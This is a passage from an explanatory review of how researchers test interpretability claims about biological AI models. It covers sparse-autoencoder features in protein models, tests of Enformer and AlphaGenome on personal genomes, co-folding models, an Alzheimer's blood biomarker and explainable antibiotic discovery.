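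Removing an inactive feature doesn't change the model's output. But when Bal set one of these features to a negative value, the output for the supposedly missing concept rose 310 times as much as the other outputs moved on average. The feature's direction could affect the output even though removing the feature had no effect.

This problem mainly affects geometric matches. Enrichment labels mostly avoid it because they start from the places where a feature is active. Researchers can easily detect it by checking whether the matched feature ever fires. Bal also tried the audit on the language model GPT-2, where only 7 of 83 concepts had a match even at a threshold of 0.5. One of those matches never fired, but seven matches are too few to estimate how often this happens.

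### A circuit for protein contacts

In *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction* (2025), Nainani, Reimer and colleagues intervened on SAE features while ESM-2 predicted contacts, the pairs of amino acids that lie close together in the folded protein. They chose two proteins for which revealing a few hidden amino acids makes the prediction suddenly succeed. For the enzyme MetXA, revealing two more amino acids raised the contact score from 0.02 to 0.58. For TOP2, revealing four more raised it from 0.06 to 0.86.

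They replaced feature values from the successful run with values from the failed run. This disrupts the model less than setting them to zero, because the model produced the replacement values for a nearly identical protein. Keeping the successful run's values for 0.022% of the combinations of feature and position preserved 70% of MetXA's score, and 0.015% was enough for TOP2. These percentages are less striking than they look, because an SAE leaves most features at zero at any position, and a feature that is zero in both runs can't make a difference.

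Many of the important early features responded to short motifs, and many later ones to domains, which are larger units that recur in many proteins. To test whether motif features act through domain features, Nainani and colleagues set a motif feature to its value from the failed run and recorded the new value of a domain feature. Then, in a new successful run, they changed only the domain feature, setting it to the recorded value. The contact score changed for many such pairs, so the model's domain features depend on its motif features.

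MetXA has an alpha/beta hydrolase domain, and replacing the layer 8 feature for that domain removed 9.5% of the score that the layer's features had to explain. Replacing four features labelled with domains that MetXA lacks, such as DHFR and transketolase, removed 38%, so on average each mattered about as much as the hydrolase feature. Nainani and colleagues suggest that the model cross-checks related folds. The labels may also be too narrow, since the DHFR and transketolase features picked out their domains with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.92, while most of the others scored above 0.95. Reporting only that ESM-2 uses a hydrolase detector for a hydrolase would be accurate but would omit most of the effect.

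*Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* extends this kind of analysis to classifying protein families and predicting function. Its circuits use less than 1% of the available features and keep up to 79% of the model's accuracy.

### Adding enriched and random features

Adding features to a model's output tests whether they are enough to produce an effect. Liu, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling of Intrinsically Disordered Protein Regions by Reinforcing Sparse Autoencoder Features*, did this with IDiom, a model that generates disordered regions, the parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. For each of six cell compartments, they found the 30 SAE features most enriched in proteins from that compartment, then used reinforcement learning to reward IDiom for sequences that activate them. This activated far more of the target features than steering, which adds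 the features' directions to the model's activations during generation.

As a control, they ran the same training with three random sets of 30 features for each compartment. They scored the results with ProtGPS, another network that predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly a protein associates with a compartment. They also shuffled the amino acids of the sequences made with enriched features, which preserves composition but destroys motifs.

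| Compartment | Original IDiom | Random features | Enriched features | Enriched, then shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Nuclear pore complex | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Chromosome | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Nuclear speckle | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Stress granule | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| P-body | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

For most compartments, the enriched features clearly did better than the random ones. P-bodies are the exception, with a score below the original model's. The random sets also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. For the nucleolus, the standard deviation of 0.28 implies that one of the three sets scored about 0.5. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because IDiom learned to activate only 55–61% of the random features, compared with 69–99% of the enriched ones.

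The last column suggests that composition explains part of the success. For stress granules and P-bodies, the shuffled sequences scored higher than the originals. Composition mattered even more for sequences that Liu and colleagues designed to activate genes. Shuffling lowered their predicted strength only from 11.2 to 8.7, still well above the 5.3 of natural sequences.

All of these outcomes are predictions, and nobody has yet tested the sequences in cells. ProtGPS learned from the same proteins that Liu and colleagues used to choose the enriched features, so a high score partly reflects patterns that both networks learned. Predictions from DeepLoc, a separate model, broadly agreed with those from ProtGPS on whether the sequences belong in the nucleus or the cytoplasm.

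### Backup pathways

A feature can matter to a model even if removing it has little effect, because other parts of the model may compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a component that directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word. If removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which a later attention layer appears to take over when researchers remove an earlier one.

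Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is already there before anyone removes anything. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of the main component's signal, with 1 for the intact model and 0 for no signal. They found that the contribution of a later component $r$ is close to a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda .$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component counteracts the main signal in proportion to that signal's strength. Suppose the main component adds 3 to the correct answer and a later one, with $\mathrm{own}_r = 0$ and $\gamma_r = -1$, subtracts 1, for a total of 2. Removing the main component also stops the later one from subtracting, so the total falls by 2 instead of 3. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components in four chat models that judged whether statements were true, and 52 behaved this way.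 They had selected components related to truth and falsity, so the proportion may be different elsewhere.

Removing two features together can help show how they are related. The table below gives the loss of output for three simple arrangements of features A and B.

| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
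| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If A and B are backups for each other, removing both has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports the opposite for 20 pairs of Geneformer features from the same pathways. Removing both typically had 0.74 times the summed effect, and no pair exceeded the sum. The paper calls this redundancy, and the features' effects do overlap, but the features don't behave like backups. They could instead be successive steps of one computation, as in the last row.

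A null result from a single ablation is ambiguous. It is more convincing if the feature was active, the test detected other features of similar strength, and removing the likely backups at the same time also had no effect.

### Use in the model and function in the cell

Even a clear positive result shows only that the model uses the feature. In the earlier two-gene example, the model relied equally on B, the true cause, and on C. In a cell where both have activity 2, removing C's contribution lowers the prediction from 2 to 1, so the squared error rises from 0 to 1. In cells where neither gene is active, removing it changes nothing. C would therefore pass a specificity test as easily as B, while a matched control with no influence on the prediction would fail. The test correctly shows that the model uses C, even though C has no effect in the cell.

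The contact circuit in ESM-2 may be a real example of this difference. *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* found that ESM-2 stores statistics about amino acids that tend to change together over evolution, and concluded that the model probably predicts contacts from stored pairs of motifs. Nainani and colleagues describe their links as dependencies inside the model and say their work doesn't address biochemical mechanism. A motif can help ESM-2 predict contacts because it indicates which family a protein belongs to, and so which contacts are likely, whereas the protein folds in the cell because of forces between its atoms and with the water around it.

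## Altered inputs: does the model predict what a change to the biology does?

To test whether a model is right about biology, researchers alter a DNA or protein sequence, run the model on it, and compare the prediction with an experiment or established physics. Removing a feature from ESM-2 can't test this, because it leaves the protein unchanged. The best alterations separate the mechanism from its correlates, so that a model relying on a correlate predicts a different result from one that has learned the mechanism.

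Suppose that a gene's activity is $y = 2A - R$, where $A$ and $R$ are the numbers of activator and repressor sites near the gene. Suppose also that $A = R$ for every gene in the training data. A linear model with a small penalty on large weights would then learn $\hat{y} = 0.5A + 0.5R$, for the same reason that it split the weight between the two equally active genes. It predicts unseen genes perfectly, and its attributions recover both motifs. The table shows what happens when someone breaks a site.

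| Sequence | A | R | True activity | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One activator site broken | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| One repressor site broken | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |

The explanation correctly identifies a repressor site, but the model gets the site's effect wrong. It predicts that breaking the site will lower the gene's activity, when breaking it raises activity.

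### The 2023 tests on personal genomes

Natural genetic variation between people provides altered sequences. Only about 0.01% of positions in the same gene differ between people, whereas two different genes differ almost everywhere. A network trained on one reference genome could therefore learn what active genes generally look like without learning the effect of changing a single letter.

Enformer, which predicts gene activity from DNA, was the leading network of its kind when two groups tested it in 2023. According to *Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions*, it can use regulatory DNA up to 100,000 letters from a gene's start. In *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression*, Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023) ran it on the genomes of 839 people whose gene activity in the brain had been measured. The correlation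 between predicted and measured activity was 0.58 across genes, but when they compared people one gene at a time, it averaged 0.01 over 6,825 genes.

One gene, DDX11, looked like a clear success. Enformer's predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.85, and in-silico mutagenesis traced them to a single letter. Statistical analysis of the population had already identified that letter as the probable cause, and the change seemed to extend a repressive motif. Enformer may have learned how DDX11 is regulated, and a paper with only this example would have made a strong case that it had.

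But DDX11 was an exception. Enformer's predictions were significantly related to the measurements for 598 genes, but in the wrong direction for 195 of them (33%). Guessing would get the direction wrong for half the genes, so this is about the same as knowing the direction for a third of them and guessing the rest. Among 184 genes with a known causal variant, the direction was wrong for 43%.

Sasse and colleagues used attributions to find out why. In 85% of the 256 genes they examined, five or fewer variants accounted for most of the predicted differences between people. In the genes with the wrong direction, almost all of these variants had predicted effects opposite to those in the population data. The attributions approximated Enformer's output well for 95% of the genes, so the errors probably came from the model rather than the explanations. Most of the variants didn't fall in a coherent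 motif, which suggests that the errors came more from erratic responses to single letters than from incorrect predictions about known motifs, as in the repressor example.

In *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*, Huang, Shuai and colleagues (2023) tested Enformer and three other networks on blood-derived cells from 421 people. For all four networks, the correlation across people between predicted and measured gene activity averaged near zero. The networks agreed more on the strength of a gene's correlation than on its sign. For the gene SNHG5, three had strong negative correlations and the fourth had a positive one. Genes with strong genetic effects had stronger correlations, but these were no more likely to be positive. Huang and colleagues concluded that the networks can detect important variants but often get the direction of their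 effects wrong.

The information needed for better predictions was available. PrediXcan, a much simpler method, fits a separate linear model to each gene, using data from many people:

$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_v w_v\,g_v ,$$

where $g_v$ is the number of copies of variant $v$ that a person carries. On the 1,570 genes for which Sasse and colleagues could compare the two, PrediXcan had an average correlation of 0.26 and Enformer 0.02. The comparison favours PrediXcan, which trains on differences between people, but it shows that nearby DNA does predict some of these differences.

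### Where AlphaGenome stands

AlphaGenome's developers had not tested it on personal genomes, but others have. Shen (2025), in *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, used 300 genes from GTEx, a project that measured gene activity in many tissues from 953 people. Across 3,430 combinations of gene and tissue, AlphaGenome's correlation was positive in 72% and Enformer's in 45%. For one gene in lung tissue, the correlation rose from −0.81 with Enformer to 0.82 with AlphaGenome. The improvement is large, although the 3,430 tests are not independent because the same gene is counted once for each tissue. AlphaGenome still did worse overall than simple models trained on data from individuals.

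A second test gave similar results. Li, Luo and Huang (2026), in *xDecoder unlocks the potential of genomic foundation models*, found that AlphaGenome was the best of the models not trained on data from individuals, though its correlations were modest. Its predictions passed a significance test for 64 of 200 genes, but the threshold was lenient enough that about 20 would pass by chance. For the immune gene HLA-DQA1, AlphaGenome still predicted the wrong direction, with a correlation of −0.15.

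AlphaGenome does better on single variants. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues tested it on variants that statistical analysis had identified as likely causes of differences in gene activity. Its AUROC for predicting whether a variant raises or lowers activity was 0.80, against 0.75 for Borzoi, the previous best model. At a score threshold where 90% of predictions are correct, AlphaGenome covers 41% of the variants and Borzoi 19%. The scores are less informative about the size of the effect. Their rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.50, but only 0.10 when the sign was ignored.

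These results depend heavily on how researchers choose the variants. People inherit DNA in blocks, so a variant that has no effect on a gene's activity can still be associated with it because it is usually inherited with one that does. Sun, Mews and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary associated variants with likely causal ones in blood samples from 668 people in *Evaluating sequence-to-function deep learning models for ancestry-stratified regulatory variant effect prediction*. For ordinary variants close to a gene's start, AlphaGenome and Borzoi predicted the direction of the effect correctly only 50–55% of the time. For likely causal variants in the same region, AlphaGenome's predictions had a correlation with the measured effects of 0.75 in African American participants and 0.80 in non-Hispanic white participants, though these figures come from few variants.

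A good model could easily score near 50% on the ordinary variants. Suppose that it gets the direction right for 85% of causal variants and that its answers for the inactive ones are no better than a coin toss. If 10% of the variants are causal, it will agree with the data

$$0.10 \times 0.85 + 0.90 \times 0.50 = 53.5\%$$

of the time. This doesn't excuse the poor results on personal genomes, however. There, the model receives a person's whole sequence around the gene, normally including any causal single-letter variants, so nobody has to decide in advance which ones matter.

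Part of the remaining problem is that models have trouble using regulatory DNA far from a gene. *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters* (2023) found that sequence-based models mostly ignored it. AlphaGenome does somewhat better, but its developers still list the influence of DNA more than 100,000 letters away as an open problem.

### Training on people's genomes

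An obvious remedy is to train the networks on differences between people. Li and colleagues did this with 50 people and 200 genes, using several pretrained models. For the same genes in new people, the best version reached an average correlation of 0.194, about as good as a PrediXcan-style model. For genes on chromosomes left out of training, the correlation stayed near zero, even when they raised the number of people to 250. Two 2026 papers, *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data* (Rastogi, Reddy and colleagues) and *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*, report the same difference between genes used in training and genes left out.

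*A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes* (Spiro, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows how misleading it can be when an explanation matches known biology. Enformer had predicted the wrong direction for the gene GSTM3. A smaller network trained on personal genomes got the direction right and predicted well in new people. In-silico mutagenesis, used to explain the network's predictions, revealed a repressive motif that matched the transcription factor HLF, and the likely causal variant disrupts this motif.

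If the network had learned general rules about such motifs, it should also have predicted differences between people for other genes, but it couldn't. Training on more genes even made it less accurate on the original ones. Spiro and colleagues concluded that it had mainly learned which variants are predictive at each gene. They had more success with DNA methylation, a chemical mark on DNA, where training on 100,000 regions slightly but significantly improved predictions for regions not used in training.

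Testing a model on new people from the same population is a weak test of whether it has learned mechanism, because variants that occur together in the training group usually occur together in the new people too. When Li and colleagues trained on Europeans and tested on Yoruba people from Nigeria, the benefit of training on individual people's data shrank. The drop tended to be larger for genes where the two populations differ more in which variants occur together.

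They also found that a model's predictions for unfamiliar genes can improve without the model making better use of the DNA. Giving the model measurements of how open each person's DNA was raised the correlation from about zero to 0.129, but adding up the openness around each gene, without any model, gave a correlation of 0.140.

Personal genomes may still be useful for training. *Training deep learning models on personalized genomic sequences improves variant effect prediction* (He, Palamuttam and Danko, 2025) reports that training on laboratory measurements with matched genomes improves predictions of what variants do, and that models keep what they have learned about variants when adapted to new cell types. Nagai and colleagues are more doubtful about how far this can go, because natural variants cluster closely around the reference genome and are strongly correlated with one another, so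 they offer little evidence about which ones are causal. Nagai and colleagues recommend training on deliberate edits instead.

### Editing the motifs

The best-known successful prediction about an edit comes from BPNet. Avsec, Weilert and colleagues inserted pairs of motifs into random sequences, varied the distance between the motifs, and recorded the binding that the trained network predicted. Predicted Nanog binding rose and fell about every 10.5 letters, which is one turn of the DNA helix. The network also predicted that a Sox2 motif helps Nanog to bind nearby but a Nanog motif does little for Sox2.

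They then used CRISPR genome editing to damage either motif at a site in mouse stem cells and measured binding again. Damaging the Sox2 motif reduced the binding of both proteins, while damaging the Nanog motif mainly affected Nanog. This is evidence that the network learned the biology rather than a simple correlate, because a network that had only learned that the two motifs tend to occur together would be unlikely to predict this asymmetry.

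The edits tested the cooperation but not the 10.5-letter rhythm. Researchers could test the rhythm by inserting five letters between two Nanog motifs, which would turn one to the opposite side of the helix, and then inserting five or six more to bring it back. Both motifs would stay intact and the overall composition would hardly change, so a network that only counted motifs would predict almost no difference.

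Later experiments in the same line of work edited a weak Oct4-Sox2 site in mouse cells and nucleosome positions in yeast. The results mostly agreed with the predictions but covered only a few sites. Larger experiments test many more changes, but in less natural settings. *BEND 2.0* (Bjerregaard, Antoniadis and colleagues, 2026) used measurements of how 590,104 mutations in 466 genes affect splicing, the step in which cells cut pieces out of RNA and join the rest. A simple linear readout of AlphaGenome, tested on genes not used to fit it, had an average rank correlation of 0.65 with the measured effects, compared with 0.81 for repeat measurements.

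A linear readout from another network, NTv3, scored 0.56 with trained weights and 0.14 in an untrained control with random weights. The readouts also worked on a different splicing assay without further fitting. Together, these results are good evidence that the networks have learned something general about splicing.

Models trained only on DNA sequences did much worse on gene regulation. Two of them, Evo2 and CENO, correctly filled in 55% and 62% of hidden letters in the tested regulatory DNA, but their mutation scores correlated with the measured effects at only 0.045 and 0.029. Nagai and colleagues suggest this is because evolution mainly preserves what regulatory DNA does, and many different sequences can do the same thing, so the letters themselves reveal little about function.

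### When two changes interact

BPNet's prediction about Sox2 and Nanog concerned how two motifs work together. Bjerregaard and colleagues tested this kind of knowledge more widely by separating the effect of a double mutation into two parts:

$$\Delta y_{1+2} = \Delta y_1 + \Delta y_2 + I_{1,2} .$$

If each mutation alone lowers splicing by 10 points and both together lower it by 35, the interaction $I_{1,2}$ is −15 points. A model that only added the separate effects would predict a drop of 20 points, which is in the right direction and more than half the actual size.

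A model can predict the effects of double mutations well without having learned how the mutations interact, and NTv3 behaves much like such a model. In 110 genes, its predictions had a correlation of 0.50 with the effects of double mutations but only 0.05 with the interactions. Removing the predicted interactions lowered the first correlation only to 0.49. Repeat measurements of the interactions had a correlation of only 0.17, so the low score for interactions is partly due to noise.

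AlphaGenome did somewhat better on a related test of regulatory DNA, which measured how the effect of one mutation depends on a nearby variant. Its correlation was 0.26, and its predictions were most accurate when the two changes were within ten letters of each other. BPNet's success at one edited site therefore doesn't show that DNA models generally predict cooperation well.

### Altered binding sites in proteins

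Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3, predict the shape of a protein together with a ligand, a smaller molecule that binds to it. They often place the ligand accurately. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, tested whether this accuracy reflects the forces that hold a ligand in place. They altered the amino acids lining the site where the enzyme CDK2 binds ATP, an energy-carrying molecule, and ran AlphaFold 3 and three similar models on the altered proteins.

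In one version, they replaced these amino acids with glycine, which has almost no side chain, so most of the attractions that hold ATP should disappear. In another, they used phenylalanine, whose bulky side chains should fill the site. They also tried amino acids with very different chemical properties from the originals. The models still tended to place ATP in or near the original site, sometimes with overlapping atoms. Masters and colleagues concluded that the models had probably overfitted to patterns in their training data instead of learning the physics.

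The glycine version is weaker evidence because ATP also forms bonds with the backbone of CDK2, which the substitutions leave in place, so a glycine-lined site could still be the best place for ATP. Filling the site with phenylalanine is a better test because two atoms can't occupy the same space, whatever attractions remain.

Even so, changing a whole binding site at once takes the model far from its training data. Nagai and colleagues call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change while the underlying rules stay the same. A model that had learned the physics should still predict correctly, so the failure is evidence that this model had not learned it. The failure is much weaker evidence about ordinary proteins, because a model could be wrong about a site filled with phenylalanine and still correctly predict the effect of a single natural mutation.

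The task itself also favours the old site. The models train largely on structures with a bound ligand, and they have to place any supplied ligand somewhere. The rest of the CDK2 sequence still identifies the protein as a kinase, one of a family of enzymes that bind ATP at a similar place. A fairer test would also examine the models' confidence scores, which could fall even if the predicted position stayed the same. Single mutations with measured effects on binding would help too, particularly pairs of similar mutations where only one prevents binding.

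### Co-evolution or folding physics?

Protein language models raise a similar question. When two amino acids touch in a folded protein, a change in one often makes a matching change in the other more likely to survive. If one position switches from a positive to a negative charge, for example, its partner may switch the other way. Over many related proteins, this leaves a statistical trace called co-evolution. Researchers have long captured it with models of the form

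$$P(x) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}(x_i, x_j)\Big),$$

where $h_i$ describes which amino acids are common at position $i$ and $J_{ij}$ describes which pairs go together. Large values of $J_{ij}$ often mark positions that touch, although the model includes no forces or shapes.

*Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) tests whether ESM-2 does something similar. The study began with isoforms, which are versions of a protein that arise when cells splice the same gene differently. An isoform can lack a piece that the usual fold needs, and structure predictors based on language models produced physically implausible structures for some isoforms. Isoforms are a useful test because the missing piece changes the physics of folding a great deal, while the remaining sequence still resembles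 a familiar protein family.

Zhang and colleagues then applied the categorical Jacobian, one of the five methods in the audit on DNA-binding sites, to ESM-2. The result resembled the pair statistics of the simpler models. They also hid parts of the sequence and found that ESM-2 recovered contacts best when they revealed local windows. A model that worked out the fold from physical forces should need most of the chain, since distant parts can compete for the same partners. They concluded from this evidence that ESM-2 relies on stored pairs of motifs.

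The later circuit study by Nainani and colleagues fits this account, since it found motif detectors that feed into detectors for whole protein domains. It also suggests that ESM-2 uses more than isolated pairs, because recognising a domain affects many contacts at once. Neither study found evidence that the model calculates physical forces, but both concentrated on contacts and might have missed such a calculation.

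Correct predictions about mutations aren't enough to show that a model has learned the physics of folding, because the mutations that evolution selects against are usually also the ones that make a protein less stable. A mutation at a position that hardly varies among related proteins is often harmful, and a model can predict this from the family's statistics alone. The active sites of enzymes are an exception, because evolution often keeps amino acids there that the chemical reaction needs even though they make the protein less stable. Replacing one of them can stabilise the fold but destroy the enzyme's function. A model that relies on evolutionary statistics should score such a mutation as harmful, whereas one that had learned the physics of folding should predict a more stable protein.

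## From recovering known features to discovering new ones

When BPNet's attributions picked out the Oct4-Sox2 motif, researchers could check the result because earlier experiments had found the motif at that spot. For the same reason, the match taught them nothing new about the Oct4 gene. A pattern that no one has described could be much more useful, but researchers can't confirm it by looking it up in a database. Instead, they usually reason that because the method found known features, the unfamiliar features it found are probably real too.

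How far this works depends partly on how many real features are left to find. Suppose that a selection rule accepts a share $s$ of real features and a share $f$ of spurious ones. If a fraction $p$ of the candidates are real, the probability that an accepted feature is real is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)} .$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, 90% of the candidates the rule accepts are real if half of all candidates are real. But biologists may already have found most of the real features, so that only 5% of the unfamiliar candidates are real. With the same $s$ and $f$, about 32% of the unfamiliar candidates the rule accepts would then be real.

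Researchers can more safely apply an error rate measured on labeled data to unlabeled data when the labels are missing for a reason unrelated to the biology. Suppose curators are labeling zinc-binding sites in 10,000 proteins in random order and have 2,000 left. Researchers can hide the labels of 1,000 finished proteins, predict the sites in them and count the mistakes. If 12% of the predicted sites are wrong, about 12% of those predicted in the unfinished proteins should also be wrong, provided researchers use the same rule to select predicted sites in both groups.

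The inference is much weaker if researchers adjusted the rule until familiar motifs appeared, because the error rate on those motifs will then be too low an estimate for new ones. Known features also tend to be easier to find, since strong effects and common motifs are usually discovered first. In the simulations described earlier, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recovered mostly common features. A method that is excellent at finding common motifs could therefore still miss many of the rare ones that remain.

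### Features without a label

Most SAE features in protein models have no label. In InterPLM, Simon and Zou matched fewer than 20% of the features to a Swiss-Prot concept. The rest could reflect new biology, noise or an artefact of the data, but some reflect well-known biology that is missing from Swiss-Prot.

Repeating the analysis helps to separate these possibilities. Noise should mostly disappear when researchers retrain on new samples. An artefact can persist, so ruling it out takes a different assay or laboratory. For example, an enzyme's cutting preference would appear in any data from the same assay. A feature's disappearance is less informative, because a second SAE may also miss a real but rare feature.

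Simon and Zou also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describe 1,200 features from examples of proteins that activate them to different degrees. They then asked it to predict, from each description, how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72. One description identified a repeating structure called a hexapeptide beta helix, which Swiss-Prot doesn't annotate. But that structure already had a name, and Claude worked from the proteins' existing Swiss-Prot records. This procedure is good at connecting a feature to something people have written about, but it is less likely to recognise something they haven't.

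A feature can also be useful for prediction even if its function is unknown. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, used SAE features from ESM-2 to predict properties such as how well a protein withstands heat. They recovered known determinants of these properties and treated predictive features with no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms.

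They are rightly called hypotheses, because Adams and colleagues also found that many features are specific to one protein family. If the family is common in microbes that live in hot springs, a feature that only detects the family will predict heat resistance. Researchers could check whether the feature still predicts heat resistance among proteins in the same family. Better still, they could change the amino acids that activate it and measure whether the protein unfolds at a lower temperature.

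### Missing labels in a protein database

Simon and Zou found that some apparent errors in their features were due to missing labels in Swiss-Prot. One feature is active at a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif found in a family of enzymes. Every protein that strongly activated it had a Nudix label except one. They looked up that protein in InterPro, a second database, and found that it contains a Nudix motif. Another feature led them to a protein with no label for the peptidase S1 domain, and InterPro confirmed that the protein has the domain.

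These labels were missing from Swiss-Prot but already known to biologists. They are a useful test because the SAE had no access to InterPro's annotations, but two successes don't give an error rate. InterPro also confirmed only that the motif and the domain are somewhere in each protein, not that the feature marks the right position. To measure the error rate, researchers could list every unlabelled protein that strongly activates a well-labelled feature, then check a random sample.

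The explanation probably wasn't necessary either, since InterPro had already identified both proteins and BLAST probably could have too.

The third example is a feature that is active in certain bacterial enzymes, which attach sugars to other molecules. Simon and Zou used it to suggest where these enzymes bind magnesium and a sugar-carrying molecule. Most of the proteins that activate the feature have no labels for these sites, so Simon and Zou transferred the positions from one protein that has them. They say the suggestions still need validation.

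The suggestions may well be right, since related enzymes often bind the same molecules at matching positions. But the Nudix result lends them little support, because it concerned a single unlabelled protein that stood out among many labelled ones, and these suggestions about many proteins are based on only one labelled protein.

### An Alzheimer's signal in blood

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, reports a discovery about the disease. Goodfire sells tools for studying the inside of AI models. Its partner, Prima Mente, is a neuroscience company that had built Pleiades, a seven-billion-parameter foundation model that reads DNA together with methylation, the chemical mark mentioned earlier.

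Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente used Pleiades to analyse these fragments from 81 people, about half of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis, and trained a classifier to tell the patients from the healthy people. The two groups were well matched for age and sex.

Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, so Goodfire expected the classifier to rely on methylation. Simple probes showed that the model's last layer encodes both methylation and fragment length. To find out which the classifier uses, the team trained an SAE on that layer and calculated attributions for the SAE's features. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

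The team then tested the idea without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and resampled the training data 100 times. They used the eleven candidates that were selected at least 90 times in a logistic regression. The table shows how this proxy model and similar models with other inputs performed on 25 people from a separate study, OPTIMA.

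| Inputs | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types that the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length probably contains some signal, but 25 people are too few to show convincingly that it works better than methylation. If 12 of them had Alzheimer's and 13 did not, the AUROC would depend on 156 pairs of one patient and one healthy person, and misranking a single patient could change it by 0.08.

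The signal also might not come from the disease. When blood stands too long before processing, white blood cells break open and release long pieces of DNA. If clinics handled the patients' samples differently from the other samples, fragment length would help identify the patients. Goodfire tried to reduce such effects by ranking the regions within each person, which removes the effect of anything that lengthens fragments equally in every region. Extra DNA from one kind of cell could still alter the ranking.

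The OPTIMA result is some evidence against an artefact specific to the first study, since OPTIMA differed in age, diagnostic method and sample handling. It does not rule out a confounder that both studies share, such as poorer general health among the patients. Patients and healthy people in OPTIMA may also have differed in age, even though the training data were matched for it. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may track a confounder instead of the disease.

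The proxy model did no better than chance on people with Parkinson's disease, with an AUROC of 0.51. Goodfire takes this to mean that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. But a classifier can also fail on new data because laboratories prepared the samples differently. The result would be more convincing if the proxy model had also detected Alzheimer's in samples that the same laboratory had prepared in the same way as the Parkinson's samples.

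Goodfire also found that Pleiades arranges fragments by length along a curved path, and that some distinctive points on the path match lengths known from biology, such as the 167 letters of DNA associated with one nucleosome. This match adds little evidence that the model learned the biology, because 167 is also about the most common length in blood plasma, according to *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations*. The model therefore had unusually many examples of that length. Goodfire describes the curvature as lowest at 167 in one passage and as peaking there in another. If both a low and a peak would count as distinctive, a match is easier to find.

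### Whether the Alzheimer's result needed an explanation

The explanation changed what the team examined first, and Goodfire presents this as its main contribution. But fragment length was already an obvious candidate, because it is one of the most thoroughly studied properties of DNA in blood and researchers have used it widely to detect cancer, as Goodfire notes. Cui, Du and colleagues (2020) compared fragment lengths in 48 stroke patients and 20 healthy people in *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients*.

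The review *Cell-Free DNA Fragmentomics* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023) had also reported that fragmentation patterns differ between healthy and diseased people in general, and another review, *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (2025), had discussed their use in neurodegenerative diseases. Goodfire makes the narrower claim that nobody had systematically applied these patterns to Alzheimer's.

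A researcher could have built the same proxy model without Pleiades by calculating the standard measures of fragment length and fitting a logistic regression. It is less clear that anyone would have prioritised length over methylation, which the Alzheimer's literature favoured.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* is a customer story that advertises its platform, and Prima Mente hopes to move towards approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. Experimental validation was still under way, according to the customer story. For now, fragment length is a plausible lead for Alzheimer's testing, and larger studies could show fairly quickly whether it holds up.

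### A new class of antibiotics

The next case has the strongest test, because researchers tried the predicted compounds on bacteria and then in mice. Wong and Collins (2023) summarise the work in *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics*. Their team first measured whether 39,312 compounds stop the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus* and whether they kill three types of human cell. They then trained graph neural networks on these results. These networks treat a molecule as atoms joined by bonds.

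The networks then made predictions for 12,076,365 other compounds. The team kept those with high predicted activity, low predicted toxicity, a novel structure and properties suitable for a medicine, which left 3,646 compounds, or about 3 in every 10,000.

To explain a prediction, the team repeatedly removed atoms and bonds from the molecule and ran the network on what was left. They called a piece that kept much of the predicted activity the molecule's "rationale". They calculated rationales for 380 compounds, tested compounds from this group in the laboratory and focused on one rationale that two active compounds shared.

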